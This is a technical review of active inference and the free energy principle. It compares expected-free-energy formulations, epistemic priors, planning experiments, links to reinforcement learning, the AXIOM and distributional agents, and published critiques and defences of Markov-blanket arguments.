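The variational free energy of the enlarged model equals the average G of the agent's plans plus a complexity term and a constant. G is now risk over states plus ambiguity minus novelty, where novelty is the expected information gain about θ.

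So planning with expected free energy can take the form of ordinary variational inference. This doesn't fully answer the challenge, because the researchers constructed the priors to make G appear, as they acknowledge. If they had raised the third factor to the fifth power, the agent would give novelty five times as much weight, and if they had inverted it, the agent would avoid learning, but in both cases it would still minimise a variational free energy. The factors are also odd priors, because they depend on the belief q that inference is supposed to produce, so the agent has to search for a belief consistent with them.

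Different versions of G rank the lamps differently. In the last two rows below, the robot's preferences concern states and do not depend on the lamp, so the risk is the same for all three lamps and we can set it to zero.

| Version of G | Working | Random | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences over observations | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Preferences over states, door as a hidden state | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
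| Preferences over states, door as part of θ | −0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The second version has an ambiguity term but no novelty term, so it can't distinguish a lamp that reveals the door from one that reveals nothing. The formula that Nuijten and Lukashchuk derived in 2025 has the same limitation. The third version favours the working lamp, but it also ranks the random lamp below the stuck one, although neither carries any information. The versions are therefore not equivalent, and even whether the door is treated as a state or a fixed fact changes what the agent does.

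### Writing the priors as entropies

In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten and colleagues prove that the epistemic priors have the same effect as adding entropies to the variational free energy of the model with preferences. They argue that the agent also needs the planning correction, the entropy of actions given states, to optimise a policy. The full addition for each step is

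H(a|s) − H(s′|s, a) + 2H(o|s′, θ) − H(o|s′)

The first term is the planning correction, and the second converts preference value into risk. Novelty is H(o|s′) − H(o|s′, θ), so the last two terms together equal ambiguity minus novelty.

The combined functional can still make an agent optimistic about chance. In the earlier example, the safe action pays 1, and the gamble pays 3 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. If we hold the odds fixed, the gamble scores −0.3 − 0.325 = −0.625 and the safe action has the lower score, −1, so the agent plays safe. If the odds can vary along with everything else in q, the gamble's score reaches its minimum of −1.72 at a winning probability of 0.60, so the agent gambles.

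### Three grid worlds

Nuijten and colleagues tested the corrections in three small grid worlds whose layout the agent doesn't know, running each method 1,000 times in each.

In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a four-by-four grid with two hidden holes. Its sensors report on every square but are less reliable for distant squares. A scan takes one step and makes the sensors almost perfect from then on.

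In RockSample, each of three rocks is equally likely to be good or bad. The agent receives a reward of 2 for collecting a good rock, −3 for collecting a bad one, and 1 for leaving. It can check a rock from a distance, which gives a single noisy reading.

In Wumpus World, the agent looks for gold among four pits and a monster. It senses a breeze next to a pit but can't tell which neighbouring square the pit is in. A scan sharpens the agent's senses for only one step.

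| Method | Frozen Lake (success) | RockSample (average reward) | Wumpus World (success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning correction | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning and risk corrections | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier method without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| All corrections | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The earlier method, from the same group, recomputes the epistemic priors between rounds of inference and leaves out the one for novelty. It does well in Frozen Lake because a scan leads to states with sharper sensors, which reduces ambiguity. In RockSample, a check doesn't change the sensors at later steps, so the check's only value is novelty. Collecting an unchecked rock loses 0.5 on average, so every method without novelty walked straight to the exit. The full method collected 98.7 per cent of the good rocks. Its average reward was about as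 high as possible, since an agent that knew in advance which rocks were good would collect 1.5 good ones and earn 4 on average.

The results for the risk correction are harder to interpret. Nuijten and colleagues attribute its gain in Wumpus World to the agent's random slips, which occur on 1 per cent of moves. In Frozen Lake the agent slips on 10 per cent of moves, but the correction gave no gain.

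The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the planning correction. The paper's abstract reports that the full method beats versions that omit either kind of correction, but the only method without the planning correction also lacks the information terms. The earlier paper on epistemic priors suggests that the planning correction is sometimes unnecessary. In its DoorKey task, an agent that sees only the nine squares around it has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With epistemic priors but no planning correction, the agent succeeded in 89 per cent of 100 episodes, as did the agent with only the planning correction. With neither, it succeeded in 4 per cent. The information terms made no difference to success here, because the agent came across the key and the door as it moved around.

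A stronger test would include a planner that treats its own beliefs as part of the state, since it would check rocks solely to increase its expected reward. Without this comparison, the experiments show that the novelty term produces useful checking, but not that an agent needs the term.

Some of the added entropies have positive signs and others negative, so the usual convergence guarantees don't apply. In practice, the researchers had to slow down the updates and tune the amount of slowing for each method and environment.

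### Planning with future beliefs

A fixed plan, like the fixed sequences that marginal MAP compares, can't make the next move depend on what the lamp shows. The agent can replan after looking, but it may never look, because every plan that begins with looking appears poor at the start.

Sophisticated Inference, which Friston and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes this limitation. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) describes it as a search through a tree of possible futures. For each action, the agent considers the observations that might follow, works out what it would then believe, and chooses its next action for that belief, so its plans take into account what it expects to learn.

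With four actions and two possible observations per step, the tree has 4,096 branches after four steps and over a billion after ten, compared with 256 and about a million fixed plans. The agent can instead infer a joint distribution over future states and actions, then read off an action for each state. According to Nuijten and colleagues, storing this distribution as a complete table takes 180,256 numbers for a maze with five locations and four steps. Splitting the distribution into one factor per step makes its size grow only linearly with the number of steps.

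Nuijten and de Vries compared the approaches in the Reactivity Maze. One of two locations is the goal, and a cue reveals which. After visiting the cue, the agent lands in a random place, so its next move must depend on both where it lands and what it learned. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for reaching the wrong location, and 0.33 for taking a safe alternative. The table gives percentages of 100 episodes.

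| Method | Visited the cue | Reached the right goal | Took the safe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Planning correction | 0% | 44% | 0% |
| Epistemic priors, actions depend on states | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Epistemic priors, actions independent of states | 100% | 1% | 43% |
| Expected free energy of fixed plans | 55% | 12% | 46% |
| Sophisticated Inference | 100% | 95% | 0% |

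The third and fourth methods minimise the same functional but allow different plans. Their results support the paper's main claim that valuing information helps little unless later actions can depend on what happens. The exact figures are sensitive to small changes in the setup, though. In the earlier paper, which used a slightly larger penalty for visiting the cue, fixed plans reached the right goal in 61 per cent of episodes instead of 12 per cent.

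The paper also concludes that an agent without an information term has no reason to visit the cue, but the evidence for this is weaker. The first three methods let a planned action depend on the hidden goal, whether or not the agent will have seen the cue. A plan can therefore include the right later move even if the agent never sees the cue. This would explain why the agent with only the planning correction never took the safe outcome, although guessing earns 0 on average. In the earlier paper, where planned actions depended only on what the agent could observe, an agent with the same correction took the safe outcome in 64 per cent of episodes.

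Sophisticated Inference makes later actions depend on what the agent will have observed. Such a planner would have a reason to visit the cue even without an information term, because knowing the goal raises the achievable reward from 0.33 to 1. Neither paper includes a test of that case.

### The price of information

By definition, G gives one unit of information gain the same weight as one unit of log preference, but the modeller can choose the scale of the preferences. If the robot's preference prior is proportional to exp(−minutes/λ), then λG equals the expected travel time minus λ times the information gain, plus a constant. The robot will therefore accept up to λ extra minutes of expected travel for each additional unit of expected information, where λ is the temperature of the prior.

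If the door at the fork is open half the time and the robot can't look at the working lamp, it should turn right, which takes 4 minutes. If it can look at the lamp, it can turn left whenever the door is open, which takes 2 minutes, so the average trip falls to 3 minutes. The lamp therefore saves 1 minute on average, but its information bonus is 0.693λ minutes, which is 0.7 minutes at λ = 1 and 6.9 at λ = 10. A lamp that revealed the state of an irrelevant door would get the same bonus. A sophisticated planner would count the useful lamp twice, once for the minute saved and once for the bonus.

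The bonus can still be a practical substitute for exact planning over beliefs, but researchers choose its size, directly or through other settings. In Frozen Lake, for example, the prior probability of scanning is a tenth of that of each move, which penalises scanning by 2.3 units of log-probability. In Wumpus World the corresponding penalty is 0.36. The definition of free energy doesn't determine either number.

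The shape of the preferences matters as well as their scale. Torresan and colleagues compared four agents in a grid world that differed only in their preference distributions. Agents with intermediate goals performed best overall but learned less about how their actions changed the environment.

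## Where active inference and reinforcement learning agree and differ

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward, whereas active inference starts from a preference prior. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, convert rewards into preferences with the Gibbs formula:

p̂(s) = exp(R(s)/λ) / Z

where R(s) is the reward for being in state s. At λ = 1, states with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 have preferred probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Taking logarithms recovers the rewards up to a constant, which matters only if the length of the task can vary.

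Control as inference also exponentiates rewards, but it attaches them to an extra variable for success and leaves the model of the world unchanged. Active inference builds the preferences into the probabilities of the outcomes themselves, without a success variable. Beren Millidge and colleagues, who compared the two frameworks in 2020, identified this as the main difference between them. An agent can ignore a success variable when it estimates its present state, whereas a preference built into the model can bias the estimate, as in the earlier example of the cold animal.

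If the agent can observe the state, there is no ambiguity, and the expected free energy of a plan u is the divergence of its predicted states from the preferred ones. Substituting the Gibbs formula gives

λG(u) = −E[R] − λH(q(s|u)) + constant

The agent therefore maximises expected reward plus λ times the entropy of its future states. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning has the same form, with the entropy of actions in place of the entropy of states.

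Suppose one button takes a robot to a room with a reward of 1, and another takes it at random to one of two rooms that each have a reward of 0.5. At λ = 1, the random button scores 0.5 + ln 2 = 1.19 and the first button scores 1, so an active inference agent presses the random button. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds no bonus for a random result and favours the first button. Da Costa and colleagues describe the entropy term as keeping the agent's options open, but here the robot can't choose which of the two rooms it enters, so it has no more options than before.

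### When active inference maximises reward

As λ falls, the entropy term matters less. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the limit λ → 0, the plan with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward, and entropy only decides between plans with equal expected reward. The limit has to apply to the agent's choices, not its preferences, because at λ = 0 exactly the prior would give zero probability to every state except the best ones. Any plan that might miss those states would then have an infinite score, so the agent couldn't tell a small risk from a large one.

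The best fixed plan may still be worse than the best policy. Da Costa and colleagues therefore use a stricter standard, Bellman optimality, which requires the highest expected reward from every state at every step. The standard active inference scheme weights each plan by exp(−G), adds up the weights of the plans that begin with each action, and takes the action with the largest total. In the limit, this scheme is guaranteed to be Bellman-optimal only when the agent plans one step ahead.

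At ordinary temperatures λ, several mediocre plans can outweigh the best one. Suppose nothing is random, and action A leads to a total cost of 1 or 5 depending on the next action, while action B leads to a cost of 1.2 either way. At λ = 1 the weights are 0.37 for A and 0.60 for B, so the agent chooses B and misses the plan with the lowest cost. Lowering λ to 0.1 corrects this by favouring A by 3.7 to 1.

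A low temperature does not help when the right action depends on a random outcome. A fixed plan, like the action sequences that marginal MAP compares, can't react to what happens, so it may miss a reward that a policy would collect every time.

Sophisticated Inference avoids this problem by choosing later actions separately for each possible future. Its score for an action, calculated backwards from the last step, is

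G(a|s) = KL(q(s′|s, a)‖p̂(s′)) + E[min over a′ of G(a′|s′)]

In the limit λ → 0, the recursion selects the same actions as backward induction, so it is Bellman-optimal over any finite horizon.

The proof assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities and the rewards, and that it infers any hidden state exactly. Da Costa and colleagues point out that the published version of Sophisticated Inference generally uses approximate inference, so the reward it collects depends on the quality of the approximation. Their result makes reward maximisation a limiting case of active inference, in which the terms that distinguish active inference only break ties. It does not guarantee reward maximisation at ordinary temperatures, where the agent may give up reward for entropy, as it does with the random button.

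### Scoring a policy instead of a plan

Scoring fixed plans one at a time leaves out any randomness in the agent's own choices. Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026), in *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, score a whole policy instead. Let d_t(s, a) be the occupancy at step t and ρ_t(s) the probability of being in state s at that step. With a fixed world model, and apart from a constant, the expected free energy is

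G(π) = Σ d_t(s, a)·ℓ(s, a) − Σ H(ρ_t)

The cost ℓ is the average negative log-preference of whatever follows the action, so the first sum is linear in occupancy, like any expected cost. The second sum is the entropy of the visited states. Negative entropy is convex, and the possible occupancies satisfy linear constraints, so any local minimum over occupancies is global. Researchers call such a problem a convex Markov decision process.

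An agent that minimises a linear cost never needs to randomise, but one that minimises expected free energy may. Suppose a robot chooses between two rooms with rewards of 1 and 0 at λ = 1, so that its preferred probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Its expected free energy is the divergence of its choice probabilities from these preferred probabilities, which is zero if it enters the better room 73 per cent of the time and 0.31 if it always does. The standard scheme scores each action separately, giving 0.31 for the better room and 1.31 for the other, so the robot always enters the better room. Two agents with the same preferences can therefore both minimise expected free energy and behave differently.

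The problem has no ordinary value function, because the value of entering a room depends on how often the policy already goes there. Milosevic and colleagues work with the slope of the functional, which gives each state a temporary reward:

r(s) = log p̂(s) − log ρ(s) − 1

States that the current policy rarely visits earn a bonus. Their algorithm calculates how often the policy visits each state, holds the bonuses fixed, and solves a soft reinforcement learning problem with a KL penalty for departing from the previous policy. The new policy is

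π_new(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s)·exp(ηQ(s, a))

where Q is the soft value of the action under the temporary rewards and η is a step size. The algorithm then recomputes the bonuses and repeats.

If the robot starts by choosing the two rooms equally often and η is ½, its probability of entering the better room rises from 50 per cent to 62, 68 and then 71, and approaches 73. Without the KL penalty, the robot would never settle. It would first enter only the better room, then switch completely to the other because the bonus for the neglected room would grow without limit.

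Milosevic and colleagues prove that after K rounds, the objective value of the best policy so far exceeds the minimum by at most a constant divided by K. The proof requires a step size of 2/(T(T + 1)) for a horizon of T steps, or about 0.013 for 12 steps. On a five-by-five grid with a 12-step horizon, they used 0.05 because they consider the bound loose, and the error still fell as predicted. The resulting policy spread its visits across the grid, whereas a reinforcement learning agent with the same preferences went directly to the goal.

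### When behaviour changes the data

While an agent is learning, it refits its world model to data that its own policy produced. A new policy leads to new data and a new model, which changes both the transitions the agent predicts and the costs it minimises. Reinforcement learning researchers call such problems performative.

Milosevic and colleagues prove that at least one policy stays the same when the agent refits its model and updates the policy. They assume that a small change in the policy produces only a small change in the fitted model. This lets them apply Brouwer's theorem, which states that a continuous map from a closed, bounded convex set into itself maps some point to itself. They do not prove that repeated updates reach such a policy, or that the fitted model is correct if they do.

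A delivery robot that wrongly believes the left-hand door is always shut will keep turning right and never collect the data that would correct it. The entropy term pushes the agent towards neglected states, which helps, but Milosevic and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee a minimum number of visits. Reinforcement learning agents face the same difficulty.

The full loop was tested in a ten-by-ten grid where moves slip 5 per cent of the time and one state is hard to recognise. Each agent had 2,500 steps to learn how its actions change its position. The table gives the average error in the learned transition probabilities over five runs.

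| Method | Model error |
|---|---|
| Repeated soft reinforcement learning | 0.126 |
| Gradient descent on the same functional | 0.248 |
| Active inference, planning 5 steps ahead | 0.252 |
| Active inference, planning 3 steps ahead | 0.345 |
| Reward only | 0.691 |

The last row is uninformative because the preferences were uniform, so the reward-only agent had nothing to pursue. Gradient descent is a better comparison because it minimised the same functional. It ended with twice the error of the winning method, so that difference came from the optimiser. With uniform preferences, the winning method's objective is to visit all states equally often, which reinforcement learning researchers already study as maximum-entropy exploration. A comparison with one of their algorithms would have been a harder test.

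### Functional or world model?

In *Distributional Active Inference*, Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) write that active inference has not yet brought major practical gains to the best reinforcement learning systems, and that attempts to apply it have mostly rederived familiar exploration bonuses. Two recent agents based on active inference do outperform strong reinforcement learning programs, and ablations, which remove one component at a time, give some indication of why.

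*AXIOM* (2025) introduces an agent, also called AXIOM, that learns to play simple video games from their pixels. It groups pixels into objects, gives each object a type, and describes each object's motion with a set of linear patterns. It also learns which encounters between objects change their motion or bring a reward. When its components explain a new frame poorly, it adds another, and every 500 frames it tries to merge redundant ones. To plan, it simulates possible futures and scores each by predicted reward plus the expected information gain about its model of encounters.

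The paper compares AXIOM with two neural-network agents on Gameworld 10k, a new set of ten games. BBF learns the values of actions without a world model, while DreamerV3 learns a world model and trains a policy inside it. Each agent played each game for 10,000 steps. The table gives total reward, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM, no information gain | AXIOM, no merging |
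|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 | −87 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 | −34 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 | −67 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 | 165 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 | 141 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 | 45 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 | 48 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 | 197 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 | −45 |

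AXIOM had the highest average of the three agents in six games and tied for the highest in two. Its averages in Cross and Drive were lower than those of the other two agents, although the paper claims that AXIOM did at least as well as both in every game.

The information term does not explain AXIOM's success. Removing it raised the average reward in eight of the ten games, although many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. According to the paper, the term draws the agent to states that are informative but carry penalties. The term helped most clearly in Bounce. Without it, AXIOM plans only for predicted reward, as a model-based reinforcement learning agent does, yet it still beat both rivals in nine games.

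The world model contributed much more. Without merging, the reward fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt, because merging lets the agent generalise from single events, such as a penalty when a ball hits the bottom of the screen. The agent uses a free-energy criterion to decide which merges to keep, so the functional may help by improving the model even though it adds little to planning. The games also suit AXIOM's built-in assumptions, since they consist of single-coloured objects that move smoothly and seldom interact. AXIOM's designers supplied these assumptions by hand, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation.

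Akgül and colleagues avoid predicting future states. They start from distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole distribution of future total reward instead of only its average, and add a learned encoder that groups similar states. Preferences are again proportional to the exponential of reward. Apart from the part that fits the model, their objective consists of expected log-preference and the entropy of the policy, with no information gain. They compare this objective to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. For robot control they also leave out the entropy, because adding random noise to the actions worked better.

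The first test used a grid in which the agent sees two coordinates but only one combination of them affects the reward. As the distance to the best state grew, a model-based method and an ordinary distributional method both failed, while the new agent kept reaching it. Its advantage over the distributional method disappeared in a version where the two coordinates could not be compressed into one. The test is well designed because it includes a case where the method should not help, which is evidence that the gain comes from how the agent represents states.

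They also ran 19 control tasks and included an ablation, DTD3, that removes only the active inference component. On the seven tasks with simulated soft robots, they ranked four methods by speed of learning in each of ten runs. The full agent had an average rank of 1.5, DTD3 2.0, and the two established methods 2.9 and 3.2. The component therefore gives a modest improvement over an already strong agent. In these tasks, it mainly makes the agent estimate how noisy each reward prediction is and give less weight to errors in noisy ones when learning, a change an engineer could make without reference to free energy.

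### Can an agent do without reward?

In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009), Friston, Jean Daunizeau and Stefan Kiebel claimed that an agent can learn adaptive behaviour without any notion of reward, value or utility. They used the mountain-car problem, a standard test in which a car in a valley must reach a target up one slope. The car is too weak to drive straight there, so it must first reverse up the opposite slope to gain speed.

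The researchers built a controlled environment whose forces carried the car to the target, and the agent learned to expect this motion. When they returned it to the ordinary environment, it acted to fulfil its expectations and reached the target by the same indirect route. The agent received no reward, but the researchers had chosen where the car should end up and adjusted the forces to take it there. The experiment shows that learned predictions can drive skilled movement, but not that minimising free energy discovers the solution, since the training environment already contained it. One could isolate the functional's contribution by training an ordinary imitation learner on the same motion and comparing the two.

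The usual reply is that preferences are equivalent to rewards, since the Gibbs formula converts each into the other. Rosas and colleagues describe a further transformation, the Jeffrey–Bolker rotation, in which changes to beliefs offset changes to rewards. One version multiplies the probability of each outcome by 1 + u, where u is its reward, rescales the probabilities to sum to one, and divides each reward by 1 + u. Suppose an agent must choose between the earlier gamble, which pays 3 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and a safe reward of 1. After the transformation, the agent believes it will win with probability 0.31 and values a win at 0.75, so the gamble is worth 0.23 and the safe option 0.5. It makes the same choices as before, but with more optimistic beliefs and smaller rewards.

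The equivalence works in both directions, so it gives no reason to treat reward as more fundamental than preference. A reward is more useful when an engineer can score outcomes, while a preference prior is convenient when the agent can learn its goals from examples, as the car did. In either case, the goal has to come from outside the functional.

No fixed reward for states and actions can reproduce the effect of the entropy of visited states. However, the information an agent expects to gain from each step can be treated as an ordinary reward if the agent's beliefs count as part of its state, and reinforcement learning researchers have long used bonuses of this kind. Da Costa and colleagues cite evidence that people explore and keep their options open even when told to maximise reward. They add that this doesn't contradict reward maximisation, since exploring usually brings more reward later.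 Evidence that people would pay for information they could never use would be harder to explain by reward alone.

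## Does every persisting system minimise free energy?

Friston's free energy principle holds that anything that keeps a boundary between itself and its surroundings, from a bacterium to a brain, will look as if it minimises free energy. This claim is much broader than an active inference model of a particular animal, which can turn out to be wrong. The argument starts from an equation for noisy motion that applies to living and lifeless things alike.

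### The most probable path

Suppose the state x of a system drifts at a rate f(x) while noise adds variance σ² per unit time. Over a short time δ, x changes by f(x)δ plus a Gaussian error with variance σ²δ, so a change of Δx has a probability density proportional to

exp(−(Δx − f(x)δ)² / (2σ²δ))

The density of a whole path is the product of these factors. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, which becomes an integral as δ shrinks. Apart from a constant and one correction, the result is

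S[x] = ∫₀ᵀ [(dx/dt − f(x))²/(2σ²) + ½f′(x)] dt

This functional is the Onsager–Machlup action, and the correction is the term ½f′(x). Noisy paths are jagged, so we compare smooth paths by the chance that the system stays inside a narrow tube around each one. A drift that pushes neighbouring paths apart lowers that chance, and the correction accounts for this. If f is linear, the correction is the same for every path.

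The path with the smallest action is the most probable one. For a grain of dust in a steady breeze of speed c, that path is to drift at speed c. If we also know that the grain went from 0 to 1 in one second, expanding the square in the action gives the integral of squared velocity, which is the functional that opened the report, plus terms that are equal for all such paths. The most probable path is therefore again steady motion, x = t. The grain is 1.18 times as likely to stay close to x = t as to x = t² when σ² = 1, and 17 million times as likely when σ² = 0.01.

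The grain has no goals or beliefs, and the same reasoning works for any drift f. A moth drawn to a lamp and a moth repelled by it have opposite drifts, but the most probable path of each minimises the action defined by its own drift. Friston adds a boundary to get from path action to free energy.

### From a boundary to a belief

The principle divides all states into four groups. Internal states μ lie inside the system and external states η lie outside it. Sensory states s and active states a form the boundary between them. In a cell, the sensory states could be those of the membrane and the active states those of the protein filaments beneath it. The table gives the version of the principle for systems in a steady state.

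| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Partition | External states don't directly affect μ or a, internal states don't directly affect η or s, and each group has its own independent noise | Inside and outside interact only through the boundary |
| Steady state | In the long run, every combination of states has a fixed probability | Every combination has a definite surprisal |
| Markov blanket | For any given s and a, η and μ are statistically independent | The boundary contains everything that the inside reveals about the outside |
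| Flow | Circulating motion doesn't link internal and active states to the other two groups | Apart from circulation, μ and a drift down the slope of surprisal |
| Mapping | The average internal state for a given s and a identifies the distribution of η | The average internal state can stand for a belief about η |

In the fourth step, the drift of a system in a steady state has two parts. One moves the system towards more probable states, and the other, called solenoidal flow, circulates among equally probable states, like water going round a bowl.

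The conclusion follows from the definition of variational free energy, which is surprisal plus the KL divergence of the belief from the exact posterior. The mapping sets the belief equal to the exact posterior, so the divergence is zero and free energy equals surprisal. A system that drifts down the gradient of surprisal therefore also drifts down the gradient of free energy.

A row of three metal blocks meets these conditions. The end blocks exchange heat with the middle one and with the room, and every block receives small random amounts of heat. Let η, b and μ be the temperatures of the left, middle and right blocks, relative to the room:

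dη/dt = ½b − η + noise

db/dt = ½η + ½μ − b + noise

dμ/dt = ½b − μ + noise

If the noise has variance 2 per unit time, then for any given b the two end temperatures are independent, each with mean b/2 and variance 1. The middle block is therefore a Markov blanket, although with a single variable we can't divide it into sensory and active states. Now treat μ as the belief that η is Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1. The free energy of this belief, given b, is

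F = ½(μ − b/2)² − log p(b)

and its downward slope in μ is ½b − μ, exactly the rate at which the right-hand block drifts. Ordinary cooling is thus gradient descent on variational free energy.

The right-hand block is a poor predictor of the left-hand one, though. The variance of η is 1.5, which falls to 1.33 given μ and to 1 given b. Knowing μ as well as b doesn't reduce it further.

### Counterexamples to the original lemma

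Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, examined the argument as Friston published it in 2013. They found that he and his colleagues had used two definitions of a Markov blanket, neither of which implies the other. These correspond to the partition and the statistical independence in the table. In one of their examples, the internal and external states don't affect each other directly, but their correlation is still 0.15 when s and a are fixed. This is because both states depend on earlier values of the boundary, which can't be fully inferred from its present values.

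According to the free energy lemma in the 2013 paper, internal and active states follow the slope of a free energy whose belief depends only on the internal state. Biehl and colleagues disproved it with a system that satisfies both definitions of the blanket. Their system is like a heater whose dial, the active state, wanders at random. The room temperature, the external state, follows the dial, and is a/4 on average for a dial setting a. The sensory and internal states fluctuate on their own. The belief can't depend on a, so its divergence from the true distribution changes as the dial moves. If the active state followed the slope of the free energy, the dial would therefore tend to move towards settings that make the belief more accurate, but it doesn't.

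The lemma can also hold for a belief that is badly wrong. With a fourth block in the row, the inner two are the sensory and active states, and the external temperature has mean s/2. A belief that it always has mean m diverges from the truth by ½(m − s/2)². This divergence doesn't depend on a or μ, so the slopes are right and the lemma holds, however far m is from s/2.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied to an earlier draft of the critique. They agreed that the two definitions are independent, and said that the principle applies only to systems that satisfy both, with further limits on circulation, which early papers had not made explicit. They added that the belief depends on the average internal state for a given boundary state, not on the internal state at that moment. They argued that an error in the belief does no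 harm if it is the same everywhere, because a constant doesn't alter the slope, but conceded that nothing guarantees a constant error. They concluded only that self-organisation can always be interpreted as approximating approximate inference, which is weaker than the principle's usual wording, that self-organisation minimises variational free energy.

Biehl and colleagues accept that their counterexamples don't apply to this newer proposal. But they question whether the inside of the system holds the belief at all, because the average internal state is a function of s and a. The right-hand block illustrates this, since its actual temperature adds no information beyond what the middle block provides.

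The mapping from average internal state to external distribution also fails for the four blocks. Their average internal temperature is a/2 and their average external temperature is s/2, so two boundary states with the same a but different s have the same average internal state and different external distributions. Friston and colleagues suggest that this arrangement, in which the sensory states shield the active ones from the outside, may be ubiquitous where coupling is short-range. Under their conditions, the average internal state depends only on a and the external distribution only on s, so the mapping fails in any linear system whose external states depend on its sensory states.

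### How many systems qualify?

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) applied the argument to weakly coupled linear systems, the simplest that can show the required behaviour. These systems had a Markov blanket and met the restriction on circulation only for a very narrow range of parameters. Those that qualified also needed a symmetry between perception and action that would be highly unusual in a living thing.

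Their second objection is that the argument wrongly equates the average of a system's changes with the change in its average. Suppose the middle of the three blocks is at 2 degrees. The right-hand block is then at 1 degree on average, and its average rate of change is zero. But the middle block is cooling by 1 degree per unit time on average, so the internal temperature that the mapping assigns to it is falling by half a degree per unit time, and the right-hand block's actual temperature lags behind it. Aguilera and colleagues conclude that the free energy slope leaves out the system's history and is of little use for predicting what a particular system will do next.

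In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) replied that the derivations are largely correct but not fatal to the principle. He accepted that its steady-state version is inappropriate for certain simple systems and conjectured that a path-based version would restore its explanatory power. Another reply, *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022), concerns the conditions that guarantee a Markov blanket at steady state.

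Linear systems might be a special case, so a nonlinear system that resembles life is a useful test. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, simulated two reacting chemicals that form spots, which consume one of the chemicals, grow, divide, compete and die. For about 96,000 observations of spots, Pearson compared the average concentration in a spot's core with that in a ring just outside it. The proposed blanket was the net flow of both chemicals across the spot's edge. The study measured dependence by mutual information, which is zero only if two quantities are independent.

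| What is held fixed | Dependence between inside and outside |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Flow across the edge | 0.130 |
| Concentrations at the edge | 0.061 |

Fixing the flow made the inside and outside more dependent, because the flow depends on the difference between them. If the difference is 3 and the inside is at 5, the outside must be at 2. Fixing the concentrations at the edge removed only about a fifth of the dependence. A band of the surrounding chemicals about as thick as the spot's radius screened off everything beyond it, but Pearson points out that this would happen in any field with short-range interactions and isn't evidence of inference.

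The test rules out these two natural candidates for a blanket. Pearson reduced the edge to two numbers, so a fuller description of it might work better.

### A boundary in the model or in the world

Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a feature of probability models. A variable's blanket is the set of other variables needed to predict it, beyond which the rest add nothing. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Bruineberg and colleagues object that work on the free energy principle conflates this statistical notion with a physical boundary that constrains how influences flow. A blanket found in a model depends on which variables the modeller included, so finding one doesn't show that the world contains a boundary there, or that whatever lies inside it is an agent.

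In a longer row of a hundred blocks, each block except the two at the ends is a blanket between the blocks on its left and those on its right. The statistics give no reason to treat any one of these divisions as the edge of a thing.

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) defend starting from the blanket in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*. They argue that we have only a probabilistic description of a system, so conditional independence is the only way to separate a thing from its boundary. They add that nobody can observe internal states directly, so we can say only that a system looks as if it is inferring what lies outside. This makes the claim more modest but doesn't help us choose among the ninety-eight blankets in the row.

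### Paths instead of steady states

The same paper reformulates the principle using the probabilities of whole paths. It keeps the partition and the independent noise but not the steady state. The action of the whole system is then a sum with one term for each group of states, and no term contains both internal and external paths. Since the action is a negative log-probability, the probability of the system's path is a product of separate factors, so internal and external paths are independent given the complete path of the boundary.

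Fixing the boundary's full history answers the objection about the two definitions, because the partition now implies the blanket. In the example with a leftover correlation of 0.15, doing so removes the correlation. This approach also answers the complaint that blankets are rare at steady state. Pearson's result doesn't count against it, because that test fixed the boundary only at a single moment.

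A new free energy lemma starts from the most probable internal path for each boundary path. If different boundary paths always give different internal ones, each internal path can stand for the exact distribution of external paths. The divergence is then zero by definition, free energy equals surprisal, and the most probable internal path minimises both. For nonlinear systems, Friston and colleagues argue that the internal paths differ under many of the possible mappings from boundary paths to internal paths, but they don't prove that this always holds.

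Biehl and colleagues had already noted that the original lemma becomes trivially true if the belief may depend on the boundary and is set equal to the exact posterior. The new lemma defines the belief in essentially this way. It is correct, but "the internal path minimises free energy" now means only that the internal path is the most probable one given the boundary.

Showing that action minimises free energy requires further assumptions. Active paths minimise it if, given the sensory path, active and internal paths do not depend on external paths. The system follows its most probable path exactly only if its noise is negligible. For such systems, Friston and colleagues derive a score with the form of expected free energy. Its cost function is the surprisal of the system's own characteristic sensory paths, so whatever the system typically senses counts as what it prefers.

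Because the new version of the principle does not assume a steady state, it covers systems that are falling apart as well as those that persist. For example, if the end blocks gained heat faster as they got hotter, their temperatures would rise without limit and no steady state would exist, but the path argument would still apply.

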